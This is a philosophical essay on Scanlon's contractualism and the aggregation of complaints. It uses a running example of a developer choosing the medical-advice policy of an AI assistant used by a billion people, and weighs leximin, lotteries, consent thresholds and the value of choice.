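Ann loses 2 if we move from X to Y, while nobody loses more than 1 if we move from Y to X, so Ann can reject Y in favour of X. Ben can likewise reject Z in favour of Y, and Carla can reject X in favour of Z. Every option can therefore be rejected. This gridlock is real, but it takes only three people, so scale isn't the cause. It disappears if we measure each person's complaint against the best outcome available to that person, since the strongest complaint is then 2 under every option.

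### Burdens that nobody would accept

Gridlock returns if a severe burden is enough to reject an option, whatever the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice, suggested by Parfit's work, that makes this assumption tempting. Either one person suffers agony for a hundred years, or a million people each suffer it for a hundred years less a day. Contractualism seems to imply that each of the million should withdraw her complaint because the one person's is slightly stronger. A utilitarian critic will answer that none of them would plausibly do so, since that much agony is unacceptable to whoever suffers it, whatever happens to anyone else.

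Suppose a policy were forbidden whenever it put a burden above 50 on anyone. In the town of 1,000, every policy would be allowed, since the strongest complaints were 30, 1 and 2. Among a billion users, somebody dies under each policy, so every policy would be forbidden, and scale really would cause paralysis under this rule.

But Scanlon's test requires comparing each option with its alternatives, and a fixed threshold leaves that comparison out. The utilitarian critic uses the century of agony to argue that the million should count for more than the one, not that both options are wrong.

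Requiring everyone's actual consent would go further than any threshold. *The Axiom of Consent* (Murad Farzulla, 2026), a preprint whose worked example is sharing resources among software agents, starts from the principle that no commitment should bind anyone who did not authorize it. The paper gives people standing in proportion to their stake in the outcome. A decision meets a threshold θ if those who consent to it hold at least a share θ of all stakes, and the principle requires θ = 1, which is unanimity.

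Suppose the town's residents are choosing only between pressing patients (Policy A) and respecting a refusal (Policy B), and each consents only to the policy she prefers. The choice makes a difference of 30 to each of the ten dissenters and of 1 to each of the 990 others, so the stakes total 1,290. Supporters of A hold 990 of this, or about 77 per cent, and supporters of B hold the remaining 23 per cent. A unanimity rule authorizes neither policy, although nobody in the town has died or is likely to. A two-thirds threshold authorizes A over the dissenters' objections. The shares would be the same with a billion users in the same proportions.

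Farzulla takes seriously the objection that holdouts, strategic vetoes and urgent decisions would paralyse collective action. He answers that an institution may use a lower threshold when unanimity is too burdensome or impossible, but should admit that it is binding some people without their authorization rather than describe the result as consent. Researchers can then compare the delay, bargaining costs and harm that different thresholds produce. This describes the compromise honestly, but it doesn't tell the town which policy to adopt. In the meantime, some procedure will determine what the assistant does, whether or not anyone has authorized it.

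Farzulla distinguishes actual authorization from Scanlon's test. A resident who refuses to agree until the others pay her has withheld her consent, but she has not shown that the policy burdens her. Such refusals could block every option only if contractualism required everyone's actual consent.

### Complaints without a common measure

The proof that one option survives also assumes that everybody's complaints lie on one scale. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a reason to doubt this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the world may now be so unequal that any principle of aid will fail Scanlon's test, either because it requires too much of affluent people, from their standpoint, or because it gives too little weight to the needs of destitute people, from theirs. If the strength of a complaint depends partly on the standpoint of the person who makes it, each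 principle is one that somebody can reasonably reject.

Suppose an affluent woman, from her own standpoint, rates the burden a demanding principle places on her at 60 and a destitute man's need at 50, while he rates his need at 100 and her burden at 20. She can then reject the demanding principle by her measure, and he can reject any more lenient one by his. Like the three-person cycle, this stalemate doesn't require a large population. A shared AI system could face it if each dissenter could measure her burden by her own religion while her neighbours measured theirs by their own priorities.

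Contractualists can avoid the stalemate by measuring all complaints on a single scale, but then one person's complaint will be outweighed. Scanlon accepts a *Rescue Principle*, which makes it wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when this takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Ashford argues that the same reasoning supports a *Stringent Principle*, which would also require great sacrifices, such as giving away most of one's income. An affluent person may object that this fails to respect her because it leaves no room for her own projects, but a destitute person can reply that letting him starve fails to respect him. On a single scale his complaint is probably stronger, so comparing complaints would produce a very demanding morality. That may be a reason to doubt the theory, but a demanding principle still permits at least one option.

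Some complaints may also have no relative strength. Suppose one policy leads a believer to act against her deepest convictions and another causes a different patient to go blind. Perhaps neither complaint is stronger and they aren't equal either. One sign that they weren't equal would be that adding a small harm to one of them, such as a day of mild pain, still didn't make it stronger than the other.

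The answer depends on who bears the burden of proof. If an objector must point to an alternative whose strongest complaint is weaker than hers, neither the believer nor the blind man can do so, and both policies are permitted. If the developer must show that every alternative would give somebody a complaint at least as strong, it cannot do so for either policy, and both are forbidden. Scanlon's formula tests whether anybody could reasonably reject a principle, which fits the first reading better. The second reading also gives no reason for caution, since doing nothing would have to meet the same standard.

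### Releasing nothing

A developer that fears harming somebody could choose Policy D, which is not to release the assistant at all. If people would lose only some convenience without the assistant, D wins outright, just as withholding the birthday verses did. But under Policy C, about 500 people die because the assistant declines their medical questions, and they would get no answer under D either. If dying for lack of help gives someone as strong a complaint as dying from bad advice, the strongest complaint against D is also 100, and D has no advantage.

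So D can win only if people who go without help have weaker complaints than people whom the assistant harms. Even a slight difference is enough, because the strongest-complaint rule ignores how many people have each complaint. Suppose a death from lack of help counts as 99 and a death from the assistant's advice as 100. D then beats Policy A, although about 500 people die under D and about ten under A, and it would still beat A if five million died under D. Anyone who relies on such a difference therefore needs good grounds for it.

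There are some grounds for giving more weight to the complaint of someone the assistant harms than to that of someone it could have helped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that contractualists will regard torture as much worse than a similar injury from a lightning strike, because another person inflicts it. Scanlon holds that nobody could reasonably reject the idea that each of us has a special authority over our own life and body. A patient whom the assistant talked into a fatal treatment can appeal to that authority, while someone who died of an untreated illness can object only that the developer didn't help. The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks that a town may not decide in advance that its ambulances will drive on when braking would save a pedestrian but result in the deaths of five patients. Fried observes that a distinction between acts and omissions would favour the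 pedestrian in such a case. A company may add that it was never obliged to spend its money on an assistant.

This last point is weak, because someone who owns something may still have a duty to use it for others. Contractualists also have to justify property itself to the people it leaves with little. If releasing the assistant required only a moderate sacrifice from its developer and harmed nobody, the Rescue Principle would probably require it. Here, though, other people would die as a result, and a principle about a rescuer's own sacrifices doesn't settle whether she may cause their deaths.

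Scanlon's treatment of accidents counts more directly against the asymmetry. He thinks a broadcaster must free Jones, the engineer trapped under the transmitter, but may build new transmission towers to improve viewers' reception, even though some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as his. Scanlon explains that the building project only fails to prevent accidents, which he distinguishes from both harming people intentionally and withholding aid from people who need it. If fatal allergic reactions are accidents and not answering a sick patient is withholding aid, then the patient who gets no answer has the stronger complaint.

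Fried suspects that Scanlon really treats the two cases differently because Jones's pain is certain and the workers' injuries are not. If so, Scanlon's contrast mainly helps people who are already in front of a rescuer. It gives an existing assistant a strong reason to answer a patient who is typing to it, but a company much less reason to release an assistant that nobody uses yet.

Even a reliable asymmetry might not favour D over every other policy, because the deaths under Policy B are hard to classify. Those patients put off treatment for too long after the assistant truthfully tells them about the treatment's risks. If the developer has merely failed to save them, their complaints count as 99, the same as the complaints against C and D, and only the policy of pressing patients faces a complaint of 100. D beats B only if telling a patient the truth about a treatment's risks counts as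 harming her when she then decides to put it off.

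## If some option is permitted, is the choice arbitrary?

Since somebody dies under each of the assistant's three policies, the strongest-complaint rule permits all three and gives no reason to choose one over another. This is a problem because the policies aren't equally good. About ten people die under Policy A, 20 under B and 500 under C, and Policy A also burdens ten million dissenters, which B would not.

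### Why the strongest complaints converge

Suppose a policy gives each person a burden that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. N such burdens divide the scale into N + 1 gaps, each with the same average length, 100/(N + 1). The heaviest burden lies one gap below the top, so its expected value is

100 − 100/(N + 1) = 100N/(N + 1).

This comes to 90 for nine people and about 99.9 for the town of 1,000. For a billion people it is about a ten-millionth of a point below 100.

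A second policy leaves 99 per cent of those billion people alone and burdens the other ten million, again evenly from 0 to 100. Its expected strongest complaint is about a hundred-thousandth of a point below 100. If somebody could measure complaints perfectly, the rule would usually select the second policy, because the heaviest burden would occur under the first about 99 times in 100. But nobody can measure pain, or the violation of a religious conviction, that precisely. After any realistic rounding, both policies score 100, although the first burdens a hundred times as many people.

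The strongest complaints converge on the same number only if the worst thing that could happen to anyone is equally bad under each policy. If no burden under the second policy could exceed 60, its strongest complaint would approach 60 and the rule would still select it, however many people there were. The medical policies tie because each can result in someone's death.

Even that tie depends on scoring every death as 100. Suppose instead that a patient's complaint is stronger the more years of life she loses, and that the victims' ages follow the same pattern under A and B. Each of the 30 victims is equally likely to be the youngest, so there is a one in three chance that the youngest is among A's ten. The rule would then require Policy B, even though ten more people would die, because one of A's victims is younger than all of B's, which nobody could know when choosing the policy.

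Computer scientists who design allocation systems have encountered the same feature. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, study how an administrator could distribute aid without revealing too much about any recipient. Their privacy standard requires that changing one person's data hardly alters what other people can observe. They aim to maximise total welfare, although they concede that this treats a population with half its members at 1 and half at 0 as no worse than one with everybody at 0.5. They defer the alternative of maximising the lowest individual welfare because it can be "extremely sensitive to changes in a single individual's welfare". A single person at 0 makes the whole score 0, however well off everyone else is.

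Their difficulty is a technical one about privacy, and contractualists want a single badly burdened person to have this much influence. But a single mistake can then have just as much. If a clerk records one patient's moderate reaction as a fatal one, the strongest complaint against a policy may rise from 60 to 100 and reverse a decision that affects a billion people.

### Tossing a coin

Philosophers have mostly discussed ties of this kind through a rescue case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Rocks. The tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Each swimmer will drown unless the lifeguard comes, so their complaints are equally strong. Under the individualist restriction, none of the five can appeal to the deaths of the other four.

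The case comes from a 1977 article by the philosopher John Taurek, who would toss a coin. According to *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (Otsuka, 2000), his reason is that the lifeguard treats all six with equal concern and respect only if she gives each an equal and positive chance of survival. If she always went to the larger group, the lone swimmer would have no chance. A contractualist can add that nobody could reasonably reject a coin toss, because it gives everyone a 50 per cent chance and any other method gives somebody less.

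The equivalent for three policies is a lottery that gives each a one in three chance. If no patient would die under more than one policy, each potential victim has a two in three chance of survival, and no other lottery would give all of them a chance that high. The expected number of deaths is about 177, compared with ten if the developer adopted Policy A.

An equal lottery also ignores everyone whose complaint is not among the strongest. The odds would stay the same if Policy C killed five million people instead of 500, or if pressing the dissenters harmed them three times as much. So the lottery is fair only to the people who might die, and only if their number doesn't matter.

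### Cancelling one death against another

Frances Kamm and Scanlon both argue that the lifeguard must save the five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how one of the five might object to a coin toss. Tossing a coin would be right if each rock held one swimmer, since their claims would balance. If the lifeguard also tosses a coin for five against one, she decides as she would have if four of the five weren't there. She should balance one swimmer's claim against the lone swimmer's and let the remaining claims break the tie.

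If a developer applies this to the assistant, the ten deaths under Policy A cancel ten of the 20 under Policy B. Ten deaths remain on B's side, so the developer should choose A. Comparing A with C leaves 490 deaths on C's side, so the developer should again choose A.

This result is bad for the dissenters. Once the deaths have cancelled, ten million complaints of 30 remain against Policy A, while the complaints against B still include ten deaths. Each of those deaths is a stronger complaint than any dissenter's, and the individualist restriction prevents the dissenters from combining theirs. In the town, the same restriction protected ten dissenters by preventing 990 residents from adding up their small inconveniences to outweigh them.

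In *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, Doggett (2009) denies that a rescuer who may save either group ignores anyone. In his smaller version of the case, Alan needs all of a medicine, while Bob and Christine each need half. Anyone who gives Bob his half must also give Christine hers, so her presence affects whom the rescuer must save. It doesn't affect which group the rescuer may choose, but Doggett thinks that can't make the view unfair. Suppose the rescuer must always save the larger group, and a third patient, Diane, joins Bob and Christine. Diane doesn't affect which group the rescuer must choose, yet nobody concludes that the rescuer is ignoring her. If Kamm and Scanlon insist that Christine's presence should make saving her group compulsory, Doggett replies that they are only restating the view they set out to defend.

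Doggett also doubts that balancing can be a procedure for reaching a decision. A coin toss gives everyone a chance, but the number of people on each side settles the outcome of balancing in advance, and he compares it to a rigged ballot.

Michael Otsuka objects that the argument covertly adds up claims. Taken alone, Bob's claim only balances Alan's, and so does Christine's. Bob and Christine win only when the rescuer considers their claims together, which is an appeal to what Otsuka, quoted in Brooks's *Saving the Greatest Number* (2002), calls "the claim of a group of individuals". Contractualism was supposed to do without such appeals. Brooks agrees with Otsuka's objection. In *Aggregation and two moral methods*, Kamm (2005) returned to the argument after Otsuka's criticism and examined the different conceptions of pairwise comparison she found in the debate.

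The philosopher Iwao Hirose tried to reach the same conclusion without combining claims. He compares three outcomes: only Alan survives, only Bob survives, or both Bob and Christine survive. Saving only Alan is as good as saving only Bob, since neither life matters more. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving only Bob, because Christine gains and nobody loses. So saving Bob and Christine is also better than saving only Alan. Brooks objects that the rescuer cannot save Bob alone, so that outcome shouldn't enter the comparison. This objection is weak, because people often compare two options by way of a third they cannot have. A more serious problem for a contractualist is that Hirose's argument shows only which outcome is better, not that anyone has a complaint.

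The argument also fails for the assistant. Suppose a policy were identical to B except that only ten people died under it. This imaginary policy is better than B, since ten people gain and nobody loses. It is also better than A, because ten people die under each and the strongest remaining complaint is 30 under A but 1 under the imaginary policy. Since the imaginary policy is better than both A and B, we can't use it to show which of those two is better.

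### Comparing people by rank

Leximin avoids cancelling by comparing the worst-off person under each policy, then the second worst-off, and so on until the burdens differ. Brooks mentions that a rule based only on the worst-off person ranks saving one life and saving two equally. Leximin ranks saving two higher because the worst-off person dies in either case, but the second worst-off survives only if two are saved.

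Suppose the number of deaths under each policy is exactly what the developer expects. With everybody ranked from the heaviest burden to the lightest, the burdens are:

| Rank | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 11 to 20 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 21 to 500 | 30 | 1 | 100 |
| 501 to 10,000,000 | 30 | 1 | 2 |

The eleventh worst-off person bears 30 under Policy A and 100 under B and C, so leximin selects A, even though everyone from the 21st rank to the ten-millionth is much better off under B.

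Leximin never adds burdens together, and in that respect it looks more faithful to contractualism than the cancelling argument. But the eleventh worst-off person under A and the eleventh worst-off person under B are different people, and each objects to her own burden, not her rank. A woman who dies under B has a stronger complaint than a dissenter with a burden of 30, but someone who dies under A has a complaint as strong as hers. Leximin matches the first ten deaths under B with the ten under A and lets the eleventh decide, which is the cancelling argument in another form. Otsuka's question of why the unmatched people should decide therefore applies to leximin too.

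Ranking can also make the treatment of ten million people depend on luck. Suppose an improvement made Policy B as safe as A, with ten expected deaths under each. If the deaths under the two policies were independent, the actual numbers would be equal only about 9 per cent of the time. In those cases leximin would choose B, because the next-largest burden is 30 under A and 1 under B. In all other cases it would choose whichever policy happened to cause fewer deaths. So about 46 per cent of the time leximin would choose A and press the dissenters, although B was no more dangerous when the developer had to choose.

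### A personal complaint about numbers

Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, looks for a reason each person could give on her own behalf for taking numbers into account. Zhang notes that Scanlon acknowledged being least satisfied with his book's treatment of aggregation. Zhang thinks Scanlon's version of the tie-breaking argument cannot explain why a larger group has a stronger case, because each neglected person can say only that her presence should have made a difference, whether a rescuer neglects two people or a billion to save one.

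Zhang first separates a rule's justification from its content. The individualist restriction applies only to the justification. The rule itself might still require a rescuer to count, since each person might have her own reasons for wanting such a rule.

Zhang proposes that the reason is an interest in equal consideration. If two lives matter equally, nobody should be willing to give up more to save one than the other. Suppose a rescuer gives all the medicine to Alan, treating his life as important enough to justify losing two others. Bob's life matters just as much, so she should be at least as willing to lose two lives for his sake. But saving Bob, along with Christine, would mean losing only one life. She therefore has a stronger reason to save Bob than she had to save Alan, and Bob can complain that she undervalues him by saving Alan instead. Christine can make the same complaint on her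 own behalf.

On the assistant's figures, choosing Policy B over A means letting 20 people die so that ten can live. Any of the 20 can ask why the developer let 20 people die to save the ten but refused to let ten die to save her. If the developer chose C over A, each of the 500 could ask why it let 500 people die to save ten. This complaint is much stronger, so Zhang's account explains why numbers matter more as the gap widens.

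It also answers the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's question about who in particular is wronged in such rescues if the smaller group is saved. According to Zhang, everyone in the larger group is. A utilitarian can say that the outcome was worse, but Zhang thinks this gives no individual grounds to complain that the rescuer treated her unjustifiably.

Someone who tosses a coin may reply that she declined to rank the groups and let chance decide, so she never judged Alan's life to be worth two others. Zhang responds that equal consideration already makes the case for saving Bob and Christine stronger, and that an even chance fails to reflect that. Whether this persuades a follower of Taurek depends on her accepting, as Zhang openly assumes, that losing two lives means giving up more value than losing one. In Zhang's view, facts about total value may not justify an act directly, but they may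 explain why a particular person has a complaint.

This meets Otsuka's objection in form, because the complaint now belongs to Bob. But the complaint's strength depends on how many other people share his fate. A dissenter who relied on the individualist restriction to make the size of the opposing group irrelevant would lose that protection, at least when people on both sides would die. Zhang goes further and accepts a form of limited aggregation, in which lesser harms can count against a death if they are serious enough.

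### Weighted lotteries

A weighted lottery gives the larger group a better chance without making its rescue certain. In the Rocks case, the five would have a five-in-six chance of rescue and the lone swimmer one in six. Every swimmer then affects the odds, which answers the complaint that the extra people make no difference to a coin toss. Reich defends weighted lotteries in *On Giving a Chance to Minorities*, arguing that a rescuer may save the smaller group if the lottery selects it. The paper also mentions self-driving cars that must hit either one person or several.

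Scanlon thinks that when we add each person's weight to the odds, we already recognise that there is more reason to save the larger group, so he sees no need to "reshuffle the moral deck" by holding a weighted lottery (quoted in Doggett). Zhang agrees, pointing out that nobody would hold a lottery between saving one person's life and another person's arm, even one that strongly favoured the life.

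Some researchers nevertheless recommend lotteries for algorithmic decisions, even when claims are unequal. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) proposes using randomness to distribute goods such as jobs, welfare benefits and life-saving medicines, to take better account of everyone's claims. As MIT News describes the proposal, the amount of randomness in a weighted lottery would depend on how uncertain the model's predictions are. Always giving the good to the highest-scoring applicant could repeat one mistake many times and exclude the same people everywhere.

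Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, makes a related case against decision thresholds, such as a rule that accepts every applicant whose predicted score exceeds some number. She uses John Broome's theory of fairness to argue that lotteries would sometimes be fairer than thresholds, and defends lotteries against the objection that they should only break ties. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract that also draws on Broome, proposes that AI systems should respect claims in proportion to their strength, even between people whose values differ fundamentally. It gives the scale on which AI systems operate as one reason.

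These proposals work best where a system makes many separate decisions. An applicant who loses one employer's lottery may win the next, so randomness spreads the losses among applicants. A single draw that fixed the assistant's policy for a billion users would not spread the losses, because the same policy would apply to everyone.

The odds for such a draw could be set in several ways. If only deaths counted, A would have a two in three chance against B, because A would save 20 people and B would save ten. The expected number of deaths would be about 13. If every complaint counted in proportion to its strength, the 990 million people who would rather avoid B's slight nuisance would add 990 million to A's side, and the ten million dissenters would add 300 million to B's. The few deaths would hardly alter these totals. A would then have about a 77 per cent chance and B about 23 per cent.

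A dissenter might well prefer a 23 per cent chance of escaping the pressure to no chance at all. But this lottery sets the odds by adding up complaints, so her chance depends on how many people share her objection. If she were the only dissenter among a billion users, Policy B would have about a 1 in 970,000 chance of being chosen. Nearly all of that would come from the ten patients who would die under Policy A, and only about 1 in 33 million would come from her own complaint.

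### Arbitrary or merely unwelcome

A choice is arbitrary if nothing about the chosen option counts in its favour over the alternatives. A decision is arbitrary in this sense if it is decided by a clerk's error or by the age of one victim. The result of an equal lottery is also arbitrary, although someone who believes that everyone deserves the same chance has a good reason to hold the lottery.

Choosing Policy A because ten fewer people die is not arbitrary. A defender can give that reason to a dissenter, who may still regret the decision but can't call it baseless. Anyone who thinks the lifeguard should go to the five will find it hard to insist that ten additional deaths are irrelevant here. Scanlon no longer defends strict one-against-one comparison, so his current view allows such a reason.

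The more serious charge is that counting deaths now settles a choice that comparing complaints was meant to settle. In the town, the dissenters won because their complaint of 30 was much stronger than anyone else's. Among a billion users, Policy A wins under both the cancelling argument and leximin, whether pressing the dissenters burdens them by 30, by 90 or not at all. If B caused ten deaths and A caused 20, B would win under both methods, again regardless of what the dissenters had at stake. Their objection can affect the result only if the two policies cause exactly the same number of deaths.

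A defender can reply that death is worse than being pressed to accept a treatment, and that dissenters would have to concede this to any single patient who might die. That is a reasonable answer to each dissenter. But both methods would still choose A if B caused only eleven deaths, and the reply is harder to accept when the difference is one death and ten million people bear the lesser burden.

Adding up burdens might even serve the dissenters better. Suppose the developer shortened B's consultations until the other 990 million users no longer noticed any inconvenience. The total burden under Policy B would fall to 2,000, all of it from the 20 deaths, while under A it would remain about 300 million. A utilitarian would then switch to Policy B, which spares the dissenters, but leximin and the cancelling argument would still choose A.

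## Which of a minority's objections count, and how strong are they?

Somebody dies under every policy, so the strongest complaints are tied, but the dissenters' complaint of 30 would be irrelevant even without that tie. Suppose the worst accident under Policy A left a patient paralysed, with a complaint of 80, while Policies B and C still caused deaths. The strongest-complaint rule would then permit only A, and the developer could give a good reason for choosing it. But the result would be the same whether pressing the dissenters burdened each of them by 5 or by 79.

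Scale can therefore displace a minority's complaint without causing either paralysis or an arbitrary choice. Every dissenter bears a moderate burden, while fatal accidents are graver but very rare. A dissenter almost certainly had the strongest complaint against Policy A in the town, but she almost certainly doesn't among a billion users, because the rule ranks complaints by how grave they are, regardless of how rare they are. The strongest complaint usually belongs to a patient who dies and has no part in the religious disagreement. Dissenters are 1 per cent of users, so there is less than a 10 per cent chance that any of them is among the people who die under Policy A.

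To regain some influence, the dissenters would have to show that their complaint is stronger than 30 or that the rival complaints are weaker than 100.

### Reasons of one's own

A dissenter may believe that the treatment offends God, or that the world is worse when machines counsel the sick. Scanlon admits only personal reasons, and neither belief describes anything that Policy A does to her, so neither counts as a complaint. She can object that the assistant presses her to act against her conscience while she is ill, that she may lose a way of life that depends on refusing, or perhaps that the policy treats people like her as inferiors. She has no complaint about her neighbour's decision to accept the treatment.

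The same restriction also protects her. Some of the other 990 million users may think her religion is false and wish it would disappear, but that wish isn't a personal reason either.

Derek Parfit thought that Scanlon should drop this restriction. Scanlon agrees that outcomes can be bad in ways that give nobody a personal complaint, and that we can have strong reasons to prevent them. He leaves these reasons out because contractualism covers what we owe to other individuals, and impersonal reasons, by definition, aren't forms of concern for individuals. In *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism*, Parfit replies that a definition can settle only what "wrong" means in Scanlon's special sense. If being wrong in that sense is supposed to make an act blameworthy or unjustifiable to others, Scanlon can't use a definition to dismiss the badness of outcomes as irrelevant.

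In Parfit's main example, a community chooses an energy policy that benefits its members somewhat but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. The choice also affects who is born. The people who live under the worse conditions have lives worth living and would never have existed under the better policy, so none of them can complain that the chosen policy burdened them. Parfit thinks the choice may still be wrong, and that only impersonal reasons can explain why.

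A religious tradition could die out in a similar way. Suppose the assistant's pressure led the dissenters' children and grandchildren to give up the faith, until nobody practised it. Dissenters alive today could object to losing their community. But someone born a century later, who lived contentedly in another tradition, would have no obvious complaint. To argue that the loss would still be bad, the dissenters would need an impersonal reason.

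Admitting impersonal reasons would also help their opponents. A defender of Policy A could argue that 20 deaths are a worse outcome than ten, without identifying anyone with a stronger complaint. Parfit expected the change to make little difference to most contractualist reasoning, because a person facing a great burden could still reject a principle that gave small benefits to many others. That may reassure a dissenter whose objection is weighed against slightly longer consultations, but it doesn't help when the objection is weighed against additional deaths.

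Scanlon also requires reasons to be generic. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that we can't rely on the particular aims and preferences of specific individuals and must ask what people in a given position have reason to want. So the dissenter has to describe her position in terms that could fit other people, and the strength of her complaint depends greatly on the description she chooses. If she describes herself as a patient whom the assistant urges to have a treatment she dislikes, she is in the same position as someone who hates needles, and her complaint might be only 5. If she describes the assistant as urging her to break a commitment around which she has built her life, her position resembles that of a pacifist under pressure to fight, and 30 may be too low.

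The requirement itself doesn't determine which description is right, but contractualists have a good reason to prefer the second. Someone whose considered way of life is dismissed as unreasonable can object that this fails to respect him as a rational agent. The Encyclopedia makes this point about an Amish farmer who wants none of the benefits of air travel.

### What makes a complaint stronger

The individualist restriction prevents us from adding up different people's burdens, but it allows us to add up the burdens that fall on one person, which Scanlon calls intrapersonal aggregation. A duty to rescue drowning children burdens most people little, but it could greatly burden someone who often walked past a pond where children played unsupervised. If each consultation under Policy A burdened a dissenter by only 0.15, 200 consultations over her lifetime would burden her by 30. A patient who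 relies on one assistant meets the same policy every time, whereas a patient who saw many doctors would probably meet some who accepted her refusal.

The example counts every death as 100, whatever else has happened to the person. If we instead added together the burdens within one life, a dissenter who died under Policy A would have a complaint of 130 for the death and the pressure, and the strongest-complaint rule would forbid A. Oddly, whether the other dissenters escaped the pressure would then depend on whether one of them happened to die under A.

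A complaint can also be stronger than the loss of well-being behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. Someone would bear an equally large burden under either principle, so a victim of the racist one can't reject it by pointing to the size of her burden. But she can object that it treats her race as a reason to burden her and so fails to respect her as a person. Being burdened in this way is an additional burden on her.

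A person may object to an inappropriate distinction even if the alternative would give her nothing. Suppose a lawn survives as long as nine people in ten keep off it, and a rule allows only a privileged racial minority to walk there. Someone outside that minority can object to the rule even if she would rather nobody walked on the grass. She has to identify the inappropriate distinction that the rule makes. She can't just object that the rule is unfair overall, because comparing complaints is supposed to establish whether it is.

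As written, Policy A makes no such distinction, because the assistant presses everybody. It would make one if the assistant accepted a refusal from a patient who couldn't take time off work but kept pressing a patient who refused on religious grounds. The dissenters could then object that the policy ranks their reasons below other people's. Under the original policy, they can object only that equal treatment burdens them more than others.

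Suikkanen looks for disrespect in the reasoning of the person who acts. Natural accidents can hurt us as badly as other people can, but when someone chooses to overlook our suffering, we can also see how little we matter to that person. On this account, a developer that never considered the dissenters would wrong them more clearly than one that considered their burden and judged the extra deaths worse. Scanlon denies that intentions bear directly on whether an act is permissible, so he can't easily use this difference and would have to find the disrespect in the principle itself.

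Scanlon is also more cautious about status than the racist example suggests. In a footnote to his 2025 draft, he discusses the status people have when others regard parts of their lives as generally off limits. He treats this status as an attractive feature of living under contractualist morality, not as a reason for rejecting a principle. He would probably base the dissenters' complaint on the value of security instead.

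### Can disrespect be as bad as death?

Suppose being treated as inferior does add to the dissenters' complaint of 30. To equal a death, it would have to add 70, more than twice the burden of the pressure itself. If the number of deaths is exactly what the developer expects, the result changes abruptly at that point:

| Each dissenter's complaint against Policy A | Strongest-complaint rule | Leximin |
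|---|---|---|
| 99 | Permits all three policies | Chooses A |
| 100 | Permits all three policies | Chooses B |
| 101 | Forbids A, permits B and C | Chooses B |

If each dissenter's complaint has a strength of 99, leximin lets ten additional deaths outweigh the complaints of ten million dissenters. If the strength is 100, more than ten million people have a complaint of 100 against A, so leximin would choose B even if B killed five million people, a conclusion few dissenters would want to defend.

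Some denials of status may be as bad as death. People have risked their lives to escape slavery, and some believers have died rather than renounce their faith. But the assistant only urges a dissenter to accept treatment, and she can still refuse. Even if she would rather die than hear its arguments again, the requirement of generic reasons makes it hard for her to rely on such an unusual preference. For most people in her position, repeated pressure is a serious burden but much less bad than death.

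A patient who dies under Policy B may also claim that the developer disrespected her by valuing other people's religious scruples above her life. Suikkanen's distinction between accidents and disrespect gives the dissenters an answer to this claim, at least if the developer weighed her risk properly. But her death outweighs a complaint of 30 even if the developer didn't disrespect her.

Members of the majority can also have status complaints. If the assistant served religious patients first because of their religion, everyone else could make the same objection as the victims of the racist principle. It is less convincing for the majority to object that Policy B's longer consultations treat its time as unimportant, because B lets anyone refuse treatment and the longer consultations are a side effect of that. Having to give way to a stronger complaint isn't disrespectful in itself. If it were,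 everyone who lost a comparison would gain a new complaint about having lost, and no comparison could settle anything.

### Good information and a real choice

The dissenters might do better to question the complaints of the people who die. Under Policy B, those patients hear the truth about a treatment's risks and decide to wait. Scanlon's work on choice gives a reason to think their complaints are weaker than those of people who had no such opportunity.

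In his main example, Hazardous Waste, a city has to remove dangerous material from a site near people's homes. The work will release chemicals that damage the lungs of anyone directly exposed, but people who stay indoors and away from the site will be safe. Leaving the waste where it is would be more dangerous, and the city can't evacuate everyone. Officials deliver leaflets, broadcast warnings and put up barriers. One resident, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Curious, took no interest in hazardous waste until she saw the warnings. She climbs over a barrier to look, and the chemicals injure her.

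One explanation of why someone who ignored the warnings has little to complain about is that she forfeited her claim. Scanlon rejects this explanation. He began to develop an alternative in his Tanner Lectures, *The Significance of Choice* (1986), where he observed that it can make a crucial moral difference whether an outcome resulted from someone's choice. On his *value of choice* account, people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on how they respond to the alternatives. The opportunity to choose is what matters, even if someone never consciously decides anything. For example, a person who forgets to collect her theatre tickets in time is responsible for missing the play because she could have collected them.

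In *Health Care and Responsibility*, notes for a lecture on medicine, Scanlon (2019) distinguishes three kinds of reason for valuing a choice. Instrumental reasons depend on the conditions under which people choose, since a choice made in panic may not get them what they want. Expressive reasons depend on what the choice is about, and they can count against having a choice. Symbolic reasons depend on social conventions. For example, if other adults decide about their own treatment, denying one patient that decision marks her as incompetent.

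If the patients who die under Policy B had a good enough choice, their complaints might count as 60 instead of 100. Patients who die under Policy A chose under pressure, and those who die under Policy C had no answer to act on, so suppose their complaints stay at 100. The strongest-complaint rule then requires Policy B, which spares the dissenters. But the dissenters' complaint doesn't affect the result, because the rule would require B even if pressing them did them no harm.

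This discount is also easily lost when many people are affected. Suppose one in 20 of the patients who die under Policy B received misleading information. If 20 patients die, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them received it. Her complaint is 100, which brings back the tie. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, misleading information could play a part in no more than about one death in 2,000. Truthful information is also not enough if the assistant explains the risks of treatment but not the risks of waiting.

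It also matters whether patients take the information in. Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* begins with someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on software terms without reading them. A frightened patient may treat a long medical warning much the same way. The philosopher Rahul Kumar asks whether anyone owed it to the injured person to do more to help her avoid the burden. By this standard, a patient who skimmed the assistant's clear explanation of both risks has a weak complaint, but one whom the assistant misinformed still has a strong one.

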